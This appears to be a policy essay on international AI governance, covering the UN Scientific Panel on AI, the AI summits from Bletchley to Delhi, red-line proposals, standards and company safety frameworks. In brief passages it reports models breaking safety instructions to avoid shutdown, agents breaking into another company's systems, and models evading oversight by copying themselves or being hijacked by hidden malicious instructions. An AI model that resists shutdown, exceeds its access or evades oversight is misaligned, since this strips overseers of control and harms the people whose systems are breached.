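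The Panel had published another brief, on capacity-building, by 20 November. According to the summary by UNIN, the UN's innovation network, in *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, countries can build useful AI capacity without developing frontier models. They can work with native speakers on tests of how foreign systems perform in their own languages. This is one of the more practical ideas the Panel has published for governments that want to check safety claims on a small budget.

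### Compared with the AI Safety Report and the climate panel

The International AI Safety Report series, which began at the Bletchley summit, is older than the Scientific Panel. Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice. Both follow the older model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

| | Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report | Climate panel |
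|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate from | UN General Assembly, 2025 | Governments at the Bletchley summit, 2023 | Two UN bodies, 1988 |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Climate science, impacts and responses |
| Authors | 40 appointed members | More than 100 experts under one chair | Hundreds of scientists for each assessment |
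| Role of governments | Appoint the members; do not approve the text | Nominate advisers; the experts control the text | Help set the questions, review drafts and approve summaries line by line |
| Speed | Yearly report, with briefs in between | Interim report in May 2024, full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 | Six to seven years per cycle |
| Latest edition | Preliminary report, July 2026, and later briefs | February 2026 | Sixth assessment, completed in 2023 |

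In one respect, governments are more closely involved in the Safety Report than in the UN's own Scientific Panel. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser for the 2026 edition, although the experts had full discretion over the content. The Scientific Panel has no equivalent group of advisers. It can claim to speak to every government because the General Assembly appointed its members and they come from a range of countries.

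The climate panel gives governments far more control than the Scientific Panel does. When governments approve a climate summary line by line, they can weaken its wording, but they also accept the result. A delegate will find it hard to dispute a sentence in a negotiation after her own government has approved it. No government has approved any of the Scientific Panel's report in this way, so governments can more easily ignore its findings.

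The climate panel's procedure is slow. An assessment takes six to seven years, so one that began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would finish in late 2028 or in 2029. The procedure has also become harder to complete as climate change has become more politicised, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Even the procedure of the UN's biodiversity panel, which takes about three years, would be too slow for frontier AI. Governments could instead comment on drafts within a few weeks, and the Panel could publish its replies and decide the final text. Governments would not endorse the result as they do a climate summary, but they could no longer complain that they had not been consulted.

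### Is the Panel independent?

Four of the Panel's 40 members have their main job at large American technology companies. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI for the Group of 77, noted this in the June 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations and recalled that governments broadly agreed on the need to protect the Panel from such companies. Employees may hesitate to criticise their employer even if it hasn't told them not to.

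Including the four panel members from industry is reasonable because private companies build most frontier models, and a panel without them would know less about how developers train and test those models. Four people cannot dictate a consensus among 40, but they could soften a technical paragraph that few of the others feel qualified to challenge.

In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported close links between the Panel and donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. These links do not prove that anyone changed a finding, but the Panel's influence depends on trust, and a government that dislikes a finding will use them to dismiss it.

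The Panel's main safeguard is that members must declare financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. However, the Scientific Panel's FAQ contains no promise to publish these declarations and no rule on when a member must stay out of the drafting. A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel had still not made clear how it secures and demonstrates its independence. Publishing the declarations and a rule on recusal would be an easy way to start. Critics could then examine particular chapters and would have less reason to suspect all of them.

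Governments also disagreed about how independent of them the Panel should be. Developing countries wanted states to have some way to give administrative guidance and a larger role in nominating experts. According to Oweke, richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. States did agree to limit the influence of the UN's own agencies, which compete for mandates and shrinking donations. They did not want the UN's digital office to run the secretariat alone, although that office and its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, now coordinate it.

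The negotiators left the Panel's rules of procedure vague because they could not agree on detailed ones. In the climate and biodiversity panels, a meeting of all member states decides how to handle conflicts of interest and approve reports. The resolution on the Scientific Panel does not specify who should write such rules or how. Governments already had detailed recommendations, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had sent them while the resolution was still a draft.

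Loose rules helped the Panel start quickly, and they may be harmless while members largely agree. They would matter if, say, 30 members wanted to publish a brief criticising a developer and ten, including some of the developer's employees, opposed it. The Panel should agree on who decides in such cases before one arises.

### Haste, duplication and old evidence

The preliminary report shows signs of haste. According to the body of the text, about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that had not existed in 1940. The executive summary omits the country, changes the starting year to 1945 and gives the figure as "over 60%". These slips do not undermine the safety findings, but they suggest that the final check was short. The report also lacks a chapter on method. The members called it preliminary and wanted it ready for Geneva, which is a reasonable excuse this time. The next report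 is due ten months later, for the Dialogue in May 2027, and omitting the chapter again would be harder to excuse.

The charge of duplication is partly right. Bengio leads both the Panel and the Safety Report, and the Panel's members cite the Safety Report repeatedly, including for their central idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which officials need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time it is clear. In its FAQ, the Panel contrasts its continuing assessments with one-off reports, but this does not distinguish it from the Safety Report, which is already on its second full edition.

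The Panel mainly adds breadth, standing with all UN members, and briefs on current events. It has added less on the technical details of frontier safety, and could cite the Safety Report for those. Its members could then spend more time on questions the Safety Report does not cover, such as whether governance instruments work.

Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. The preliminary report cites a study in which agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but did worse on tasks of eight hours. The members warned that newer systems had probably improved on these results. They could cite only laboratory cases of models breaking safety instructions to avoid shutdown, but by September they were describing agents that had broken into another company's systems.

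Annual reports cannot keep up with AI developments, but briefs can help. The Panel published its first brief less than three months after the incident at OpenAI ended. The brief is an "advance unedited version", and briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, so corrections are likely. The Panel also has no power to inspect laboratories, so it depends on what others disclose. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had kept the incident secret, the Panel would have had little to assess.

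Some findings stay true for longer than test scores do. For example, companies controlled most of the evidence about their own models before July 2026, and they will continue to until somebody changes the arrangement. The Center on International Cooperation wants the Dialogue's new Co-Chairs to use the Panel's work to guide their 2027 consultations. If governments included a finding like this in their common understandings, they would be accepting it themselves, as they do when they approve a climate summary, without having controlled the scientific report it came from.

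## Can the UN set norms for AI without a treaty?

If governments write one of the Scientific Panel's findings into their common understandings in 2027, the text will not be binding. Non-binding texts can still change what states do, although slowly. Diplomats agree on some wording and repeat it in later documents until objecting to it becomes awkward. Officials who have to draft a law, or the terms on which a ministry buys software, copy the wording because it saves them work. Other governments can quote it against a state that ignores it, and sometimes states turn it into a treaty. The process can stop at any point, and it often stops after diplomats have repeated the wording.

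### From declaration to treaty in outer space

Space law is the best example of the whole process. In December 1963, six years after the first satellite, the General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of nine legal principles. No state could claim territory in outer space, for example, and states would be liable for damage their space objects caused. The declaration was not binding, but the United States and the Soviet Union, then the only countries able to launch satellites, told the UN they would respect it. The American delegate added that the principles reflected international law as UN members accepted it.

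The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967, just over three years later. Its negotiators kept most of the declaration with few changes and added a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, based on another Assembly resolution from 1963. About 115 states have joined the treaty, and as far as anyone can tell, no state has put a nuclear weapon in orbit.

One compromise in the declaration is relevant to AI. Soviet negotiators wanted only states to operate in space, while the Americans wanted to allow companies too. They agreed to allow companies, provided that each government authorises and continuously supervises its own and answers for what they do. A similar rule for frontier models would stop a government from treating a developer's failure as a purely private matter. Governments have not accepted that responsibility in any UN text on AI.

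The United States and the Soviet Union had unusually good reasons to agree on rules for space. Neither could be sure of reaching the Moon first, so a ban on territorial claims protected both. Each could watch the other's launches from the ground, and few companies had money at stake. With AI, each leading country hopes to stay ahead or catch up, private companies do most of the development, and outsiders can't easily see what happens inside a data centre.

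Even the binding ban on nuclear weapons in orbit has not ended suspicion. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. Russia denied it, then vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

### Eleven norms for cyberspace

The UN's norms for cyberspace have a much worse record. In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for peacetime. Among other things, states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure, attack the teams that respond to computer emergencies, or knowingly let anyone use their territory for unlawful cyber operations. On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the experts' report. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors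 later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

Other apparent violations followed. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017 and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had hidden inside American energy, water and transport systems, ready to disrupt them in a crisis. Russia and China deny the accusations, and China accuses the United States of similar operations.

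The norms, which all UN members endorsed in 2021, have nevertheless given governments a shared basis for complaint. When a cyberattack disabled Albanian government services in 2022, the United States blamed Iran and cited the norm on critical infrastructure. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran, and the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry. Both governments could have done this without a UN text, but the text made it easier to present the attack as more than a bilateral dispute. The norms may also have discouraged other attacks, though this would be hard to observe. Still, it would be unwise to rely on them, because the states that helped write them appear to have broken them often.

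Frontier AI is more like cyberspace than like space in the 1960s. Much of the relevant conduct is hidden, it takes a long time to establish who broke a rule, and breaking one can bring a large advantage. For example, the charges over the cyberattack that cut power in Ukraine came almost five years after the attack. A norm on AI would therefore need a way to find out early who had broken it, such as incident reports or access for outside testers.

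### What governments have agreed about AI

In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, its first devoted to AI, without a vote. The United States proposed it, and China and 122 other countries co-sponsored it, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). Much of the text, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is about development: sharing technology, connecting poorer countries and using AI to meet the Sustainable Development Goals.

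Most of the resolution's safety provisions are in a list of 17 measures that governments encourage one another to take. They include testing systems for risks before deployment, letting users and outsiders report flaws and incidents, and protecting AI systems against intruders. An official could base a decent national law on these measures, but governments made all of them subject to "national priorities and circumstances". Governments also set no level of danger at which a developer must hold back a model, and they did not mention loss of control. The resolution covers all civilian AI, including frontier models, but does not single them out.

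Governments also called on one another to stop using AI systems that they cannot operate without violating human rights law. This is close to a prohibition, but each government decides for itself whether it applies to its own systems, which may be why nobody objected.

China led the next resolution, 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024. It aims to narrow the AI divides between and within countries, especially by helping developing countries do more with the technology, according to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024). ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support* reports that it had more than 140 sponsors and American support. The resolution does not deal with frontier safety, except that countries with more trained people can test more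 systems.

The Chinese resolution also shows how little a government may feel bound by a text it has supported. The United States joined other governments in favouring a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, used the occasion to criticise a proposed US Treasury rule restricting American investment in Chinese AI, but the Treasury still issued the final rule that October.

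The clearest effect of the American resolution has been on vocabulary. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" was in the title of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. American diplomats put it in the resolution, and it later became a theme of the Global Dialogue. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, Secretary-General Guterres used it again when he launched the Dialogue in September 2025. By then President Trump had revoked Biden's order, and his science adviser had told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

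Repeating a phrase is easy, so this is weak evidence of influence. National laws that governments attribute to either resolution are hard to find. Governments do draw on other non-binding texts on AI, however. In the United Nations transcript of the Geneva safety session, the Japanese adviser Yoichi Iida says that Japan based both its domestic guidelines and its national AI law on the OECD's principles. Those principles date from 2019, so the Assembly's newer resolutions may need more time to have a similar effect.

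In November 2021, UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. They agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that humans should not hand life-and-death decisions to machines. UNESCO also developed two tools for putting the recommendation into practice. Dozens of governments have used the first, which assesses whether a country's laws and institutions are ready for AI. The second assesses the ethical impact of a particular AI system.

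The 193 member states often said to have adopted the Recommendation are the members of UNESCO, not of the UN, which also has 193. The United States was not a member of UNESCO in 2021, when the Recommendation was adopted. It rejoined in 2023, and its latest withdrawal takes effect at the end of this month.

The Recommendation covers safety only in general terms. It predates the release of ChatGPT by a year and does not address models whose dangerous abilities become apparent only after training. There is also little evidence that its prohibitions have changed what governments do. China accepted the text and still runs extensive facial-recognition surveillance. The EU has banned social scoring, but the European Commission proposed that ban seven months before UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation. The readiness assessments are probably its most solid result.

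### Technical standards, and who writes the tests

"The world does not need more AI principles," Costa Rican minister Paula Bogantes said in Geneva. She wanted a common way to prove that people were following the existing ones. Technical standards can provide this because they can specify how to test a model, which General Assembly resolutions do not do.

Standards are usually voluntary at first, but a large buyer may then require one in its contracts, or a regulator may accept a passing test result as evidence that a product complies with the law. World Trade Organization rules add some pressure, since they generally require governments to base technical regulations on any relevant international standards. A company that ignores a standard may eventually lose customers, even if no law requires it to comply.

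The main UN example for frontier models is recommendation F.748.44, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) adopted in March 2025. Its backers call it the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build other products. Stokel-Walker reported in July 2026 that they were turning it into a testing system for worldwide use. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed institute, leads this work. A new ITU group, whose backers include Huawei, the French company Thales and the French and Korean governments, is working on how to verify the identity of AI agents. That could help investigators find out whose agent had broken into a computer system.

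A benchmarking standard can make two models' results comparable, but governments would still have to decide which result is too dangerous. A model can also score highly and still be easy to hijack if the standard tests it on exam questions but not on hidden malicious instructions. Bogantes observed that the countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks people measure and which benchmarks they accept.

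Some of the concern is about China. Arnaud Taddei of the American company Broadcom, who chairs the ITU's study group on cybersecurity, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while the Chinese have planned and organised. A Chinese institute could favour tests that suit Chinese models or its government's idea of harmful content. But developers now design most of the tests for their own models, so the current arrangement isn't neutral either. CSIS found that China's heavy investment in standards work has had mixed results, so it is premature to talk of a takeover. The obvious remedy for Western governments worried about the ITU's tests is to send people to help write them, and to pay for experts from poorer countries to attend.

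Leading American developers have shown little sign so far of using F.748.44 to decide whether to release a model, and they have no strong reason to do so until a major market requires it.

### The campaign for red lines

Some scientists and former politicians want governments to go beyond principles and tests and set red lines, which are prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. In September 2025 two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025). More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The signatories want an international agreement on red lines to be in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

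The organisers give ten examples of possible prohibitions, without insisting on any of them. Six concern uses of AI, such as letting it make nuclear launch decisions, using it for mass surveillance or passing it off as human. The other four concern the systems themselves, such as models that help people build weapons of mass destruction and models that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation. Chinese and Western scientists had already proposed that last prohibition in 2024, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*.

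Governments have not followed the campaign's timetable. The campaign suggested that the Scientific Panel publish a brief on red lines and that the first Global Dialogue list them in an outcome document. The Panel chose other subjects for its briefs, and the Dialogue does not negotiate documents. The campaign also hoped that by the end of 2026 either the General Assembly would invite treaty negotiations or a group of ministers would launch them. With less than four weeks left, neither has happened.

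UN officials have been more receptive than governments. In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for AI red lines, common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026), but he cannot commit any state to them.

Two groups of governments have adopted parts of the idea. On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked for mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states, rather than trigger a ban, when a model crossed a capability threshold. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day,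 Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

Britain, France, Japan and six other governments signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November, along with nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down models, including during training and internal use. The commitment resembles the campaign's proposed ban on systems that nobody can switch off, but it covers only operations "within their control". The declaration lists no prohibitions.

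The Security Council has held formal meetings on AI since July 2023 but has made no binding decision on it. The meeting of 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Its most visible result is that the Paris declaration mentions it as part of the groundwork. On 24 November, before another Council debate that day, Guterres urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), but he will leave office long before that deadline.

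### Are prohibitions easier to agree?

The campaign's organisers argue that red lines are the minimum that all governments could agree on, because even rivals want to avoid a disaster that would cross their borders. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar argument to the Security Council in September. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

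Some evidence supports this view. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, when the two countries agreed on little else about AI. The campaign also reports that the same six areas of risk came up independently at all its workshops. But people who attend a workshop on red lines are likely to favour them, and agreeing that an area is dangerous is much easier than agreeing what to ban.

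The agreements of 2026 suggest that governments accept testing, evaluation and incident reporting more readily than bans. Even the narrow deal between the United States and China that the Center on International Cooperation describes is about AI incidents. Perhaps nobody proposed a short list of bans, or perhaps governments find it easier to promise to share information than to give something up.

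The UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning, which the campaign cites as a success, is a warning that governments can agree on the core of a ban and still fail to agree on its limits. Almost every government opposed cloning a human being to produce a baby, and in 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against it. Others, including the United States, also wanted to ban cloning human embryos for medical research. The treaty talks collapsed over this disagreement, and the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Several governments that opposed the declaration said they would not follow it.

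Many of the proposed bans on AI have the same problem.

| Proposed prohibition | What has already been accepted | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| AI control of nuclear launches | The American and Chinese presidents' statement of 2024 | Whether AI may analyse warnings of an attack |
| Helping people make biological or chemical weapons | Treaties against the weapons themselves | How much help from a model is too much |
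| Mass surveillance and social scoring | UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation | Where ordinary policing ends |
| Uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | The 2015 norm against damaging such infrastructure | Defenders want the same abilities |
| Self-copying or self-improvement without human authorisation | A statement by scientists, not states | The developer could give the authorisation |
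| Systems that nobody can shut down | A narrower promise in the Paris declaration | Nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model |

Governments find it easier to agree on a prohibition when few of them want to do what it forbids and the wording is general. To apply the prohibition to a particular AI model, they need definitions, tests and someone to check the results, which is most of what full regulation would require.

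Biological weapons are probably the best place to start. Nearly every state has already renounced them by treaty, so the General Assembly could declare using AI to develop them equally unacceptable without asking governments to give up anything new. Experts would then have to specify what an AI model must not help with. In March 2026, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began listing ways people could misuse AI in its own field, and that list could serve as a template for biology.

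## What have the AI summits achieved?

A government that wants an agreement on AI within months can call a summit instead of going through the UN General Assembly. The host needs nobody's permission and decides whom to invite and what to discuss. Officials, including leaders' personal representatives (known as sherpas), settle a short text in advance, so ministers and heads of government have little to do but endorse it. Before the Delhi summit of February 2026, for example, officials from EU member states received a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), that left the number of endorsing countries blank.

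The leaders' attendance creates a deadline, because a host that has invited presidents and the world's press wants something to announce by the end. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that this visibility helps sherpas, the officials who prepare the summit for leaders, get meaningful commitments from the other participants. Their memo drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits.

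Summits are also faster because no single government can block the result, as one can when UN members work by consensus. A government that dislikes the text can decline to sign, and the others publish it anyway. Britain announced the first AI summit in June 2023 and held it less than five months later. UN members took more than 21 months after agreeing the Global Digital Compact to open the first Global Dialogue.

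The disadvantage is that each new host can change the focus. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit", France an "AI Action Summit" and India an "AI Impact Summit", and the agendas changed along with the names. The series has no permanent secretariat to remind a new host what governments promised at the previous meeting.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Notable absences | Frontier risks in the text |
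|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None | Misuse, loss of control and possibly catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | China | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evading human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and the EU | United States, United Kingdom | Hardly any |
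| Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agency | None among the leading AI countries | None by name |

At Bletchley, governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists both the United States and China among its endorsers, which was probably the summit's main diplomatic achievement. No participating government publicly refused to endorse it, and New Zealand joined almost a year later. But the endorsers promised only to build a shared understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ by country.

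On the second day, a smaller group of ten governments, the EU and ten companies agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not in this group. The governments also planned to share results with other countries where a model would be used, when they could do so safely. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute to do such testing, and the summit started the series that became the International AI Safety Report. The British government told Parliament that it had also encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies.

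Six months later, Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit together, mostly online. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, calling safety, innovation and inclusivity related goals. In a more specific text, ministers named two abilities that could make a model severely dangerous: helping non-state groups to make or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by copying itself without permission. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024) includes both texts and the lists of endorsers. Brazil, China and Ireland, which had all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, were not among the 27 countries whose ministers endorsed the second text, while Mexico and New Zealand were.

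The ministers also planned to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit in France. That summit produced no agreed thresholds, so companies still set their own. A secretariat could have put the item on the next agenda, though it could not have forced governments to agree on thresholds.

France, which co-chaired the Paris summit with India, had priorities other than safety. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that participating organisations hastily arranged sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. The organisers put discussion of the new International AI Safety Report in a back room. US Vice President JD Vance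 told delegates he had not come to talk about AI safety.

The United States and Britain refused to endorse the Paris statement. Observers linked the American refusal to wording on diversity and inclusion. Britain wanted more "practical clarity on global governance" and more attention to national security. Britain's refusal was therefore partly a complaint that the text was too weak, although commentators often treat the two refusals as the same. Some other governments from the Bletchley process also declined to endorse it, according to RUSI. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* lists a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI among the summit's main products, along with Current AI, a foundation that supports AI in the public interest and started with $400 million. These may be useful, but they do little for frontier safety.

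The Delhi summit had 600,000 recorded participants, compared with over 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley, according to Alanoca and Okolo's *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (2026). It was the first summit in the series open to people without an invitation. The United States, China, Britain and Russia endorsed its declaration. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, bringing the total to 91 countries and organisations.

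The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published in full by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, does not contain the word "safety". Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", governments recognised the importance of security, technical solutions and "industry-led voluntary measures", but they did not mention frontier models, catastrophic harm or loss of control. The product most relevant to safety is the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that any country can adapt. It might be useful to a regulator without its own test laboratory. Most of the other products concern access to AI, training and scientific research. Governments "took note" of several of them, a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge a document without approving it.

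Between the Bletchley and Delhi summits, the number of endorsers roughly tripled while the safety content almost disappeared. Wider support need not weaken a text, since governments as different as China, Nigeria and the United States all endorsed the Bletchley one. But a host that wants a record number of endorsers has good reason to remove anything that might lead a country to refuse.

### What companies promised in Seoul

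The summits' most detailed promises came from companies. On the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. Four more signed later.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it would deal with severe risks. It would have to assess its models throughout their life cycle, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds. If it could not keep a model's risks below them, it would not develop or deploy that model, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported. The companies also promised to be appropriately transparent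 to outsiders, including governments.

For example, a company's framework might say that a model is too dangerous if it gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The company is then supposed to test each new model for that ability. If the model comes close to the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as filters and tighter security around the model's files, and checks whether they work. If they don't, it has to stop. The company makes all of these judgements, including where to set the threshold, unless it agrees to let others take part.

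Many companies missed the deadline. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a civil society tracker which found that six of the original 16 signatories had complied, four had partly complied and six had fallen short. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025).

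The other eight included all three Chinese signatories: Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists Mistral AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates as having published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing practices without covering severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Two of the best-known Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had never signed.

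Some companies would have published frameworks without a summit, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all done before Seoul. The other nine followed afterwards, and publicly promising to do so by a set date probably encouraged some of them. No UN text on AI seems to have led so many companies to do something specific within two years.

The content of the frameworks is less encouraging. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries, and found many of the commitments vague. It also found that a company that adopted the best practice among its competitors on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. A typical company could therefore improve a great deal by adopting what others already do, but would still fall well short of the criteria.

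One of the most common gaps concerned the central promise from Seoul. Most companies did not specify a capability at which they would pause development. Without that threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has broken its promise to stop. A company can also rewrite its framework when a threshold becomes inconvenient, and no government has agreed to do anything about it.

Lawmakers have since made part of the arrangement compulsory. Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also built on the summit commitments, according to Velasco and colleagues. People hope UN norms will progress in the same way from promise to soft law to binding law, and here it took less than two years. But it happened in places that were already inclined to regulate, and the Chinese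 companies that had published nothing were mostly outside their jurisdiction.

### The network of safety institutes

Leaders in Seoul also wanted an international network of public bodies that test AI models and study their risks. The network started work in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had not been part of the leaders' group in Seoul. China was not a member, and Velasco and colleagues warned in 2025 that relying heavily on the network could make Chinese officials feel excluded from the summits.

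Before one government can rely on another's tests, competent institutes testing the same model should get about the same result. The members began checking this with joint exercises. In the first, American, British and Singaporean specialists led tests of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, covering its general knowledge, its accuracy when answering from a given text and its performance in several languages. In the second, members tested safeguards in ten languages, including Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu, and found that they were often somewhat weaker outside English. In the third, members tested agents for data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity risks, and found that settings evaluators might not bother to record could change the outcome.

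The members used these exercises mainly to work out how to test models. They did not use them to decide whether a company could release a model, and for the first two they chose models that were already public. Only two countries took part in the tests that were closer to what leaders had discussed at Bletchley. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. They could do so because the companies had agreed to give them access.

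In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave it a narrower focus on crime and national security. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Its new tasks included protecting American companies from foreign regulation that the US government considered burdensome. In December 2025 the institutes' network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator.

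Testing has continued despite the changes of name. In May 2026 the American centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, in addition to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These may matter more for frontier safety than the old name did. It is less clear what other governments will learn from the tests. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme for early government access to models, led by the Treasury and the security agencies. The centre's parent agency has only a consultative role, and Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the scheme would be connected to the centre's evaluations. Security agencies are usually reluctant to share what they find, even with allies.

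The network is still one of the more useful outcomes of the summits, because its members can keep working between them. It would be more useful if members regularly shared results on unreleased models, as governments at Bletchley said they planned to. It also needs a way to compare methods with Chinese testers. China has set up an AI safety association with evaluation centres in Beijing and Shanghai, so the network has counterparts to talk to.

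### Military AI and the G7

A separate series of summits deals with military AI, which the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel are not allowed to cover. Its third meeting took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 countries that sent delegations, only 35 signed the final declaration on responsible military use, and neither the United States nor China did, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Both countries had endorsed the outcome of the first meeting, in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the main text but China did not.

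The organisers kept the subject narrow and the declaration non-binding, but they still lost support. Officials may have worried that general words about responsibility would later become a standard for judging particular weapons, and they had no reliable way to check whether a rival was keeping its word. China did not sign, although its delegation told the meeting that weapons must remain under human control, a principle most of the signatories would accept.

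The G7 is a much smaller group. At Évian in June 2026, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce, along with several startups, to a working lunch with the leaders. This was the first such session devoted entirely to AI. Tanner and colleagues call it unprecedented, but Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, points out that G7 leaders had held a formal session with internet executives at Deauville in 2011.

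The summit came at an awkward time for America's allies. Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed weaknesses in software that their governments and companies depended on, and a few days before the summit, the US government had restricted access to the most advanced American models. Kirton hoped the executives would persuade President Trump that he needed his G7 partners, partly because companies do not want to follow several different sets of rules.

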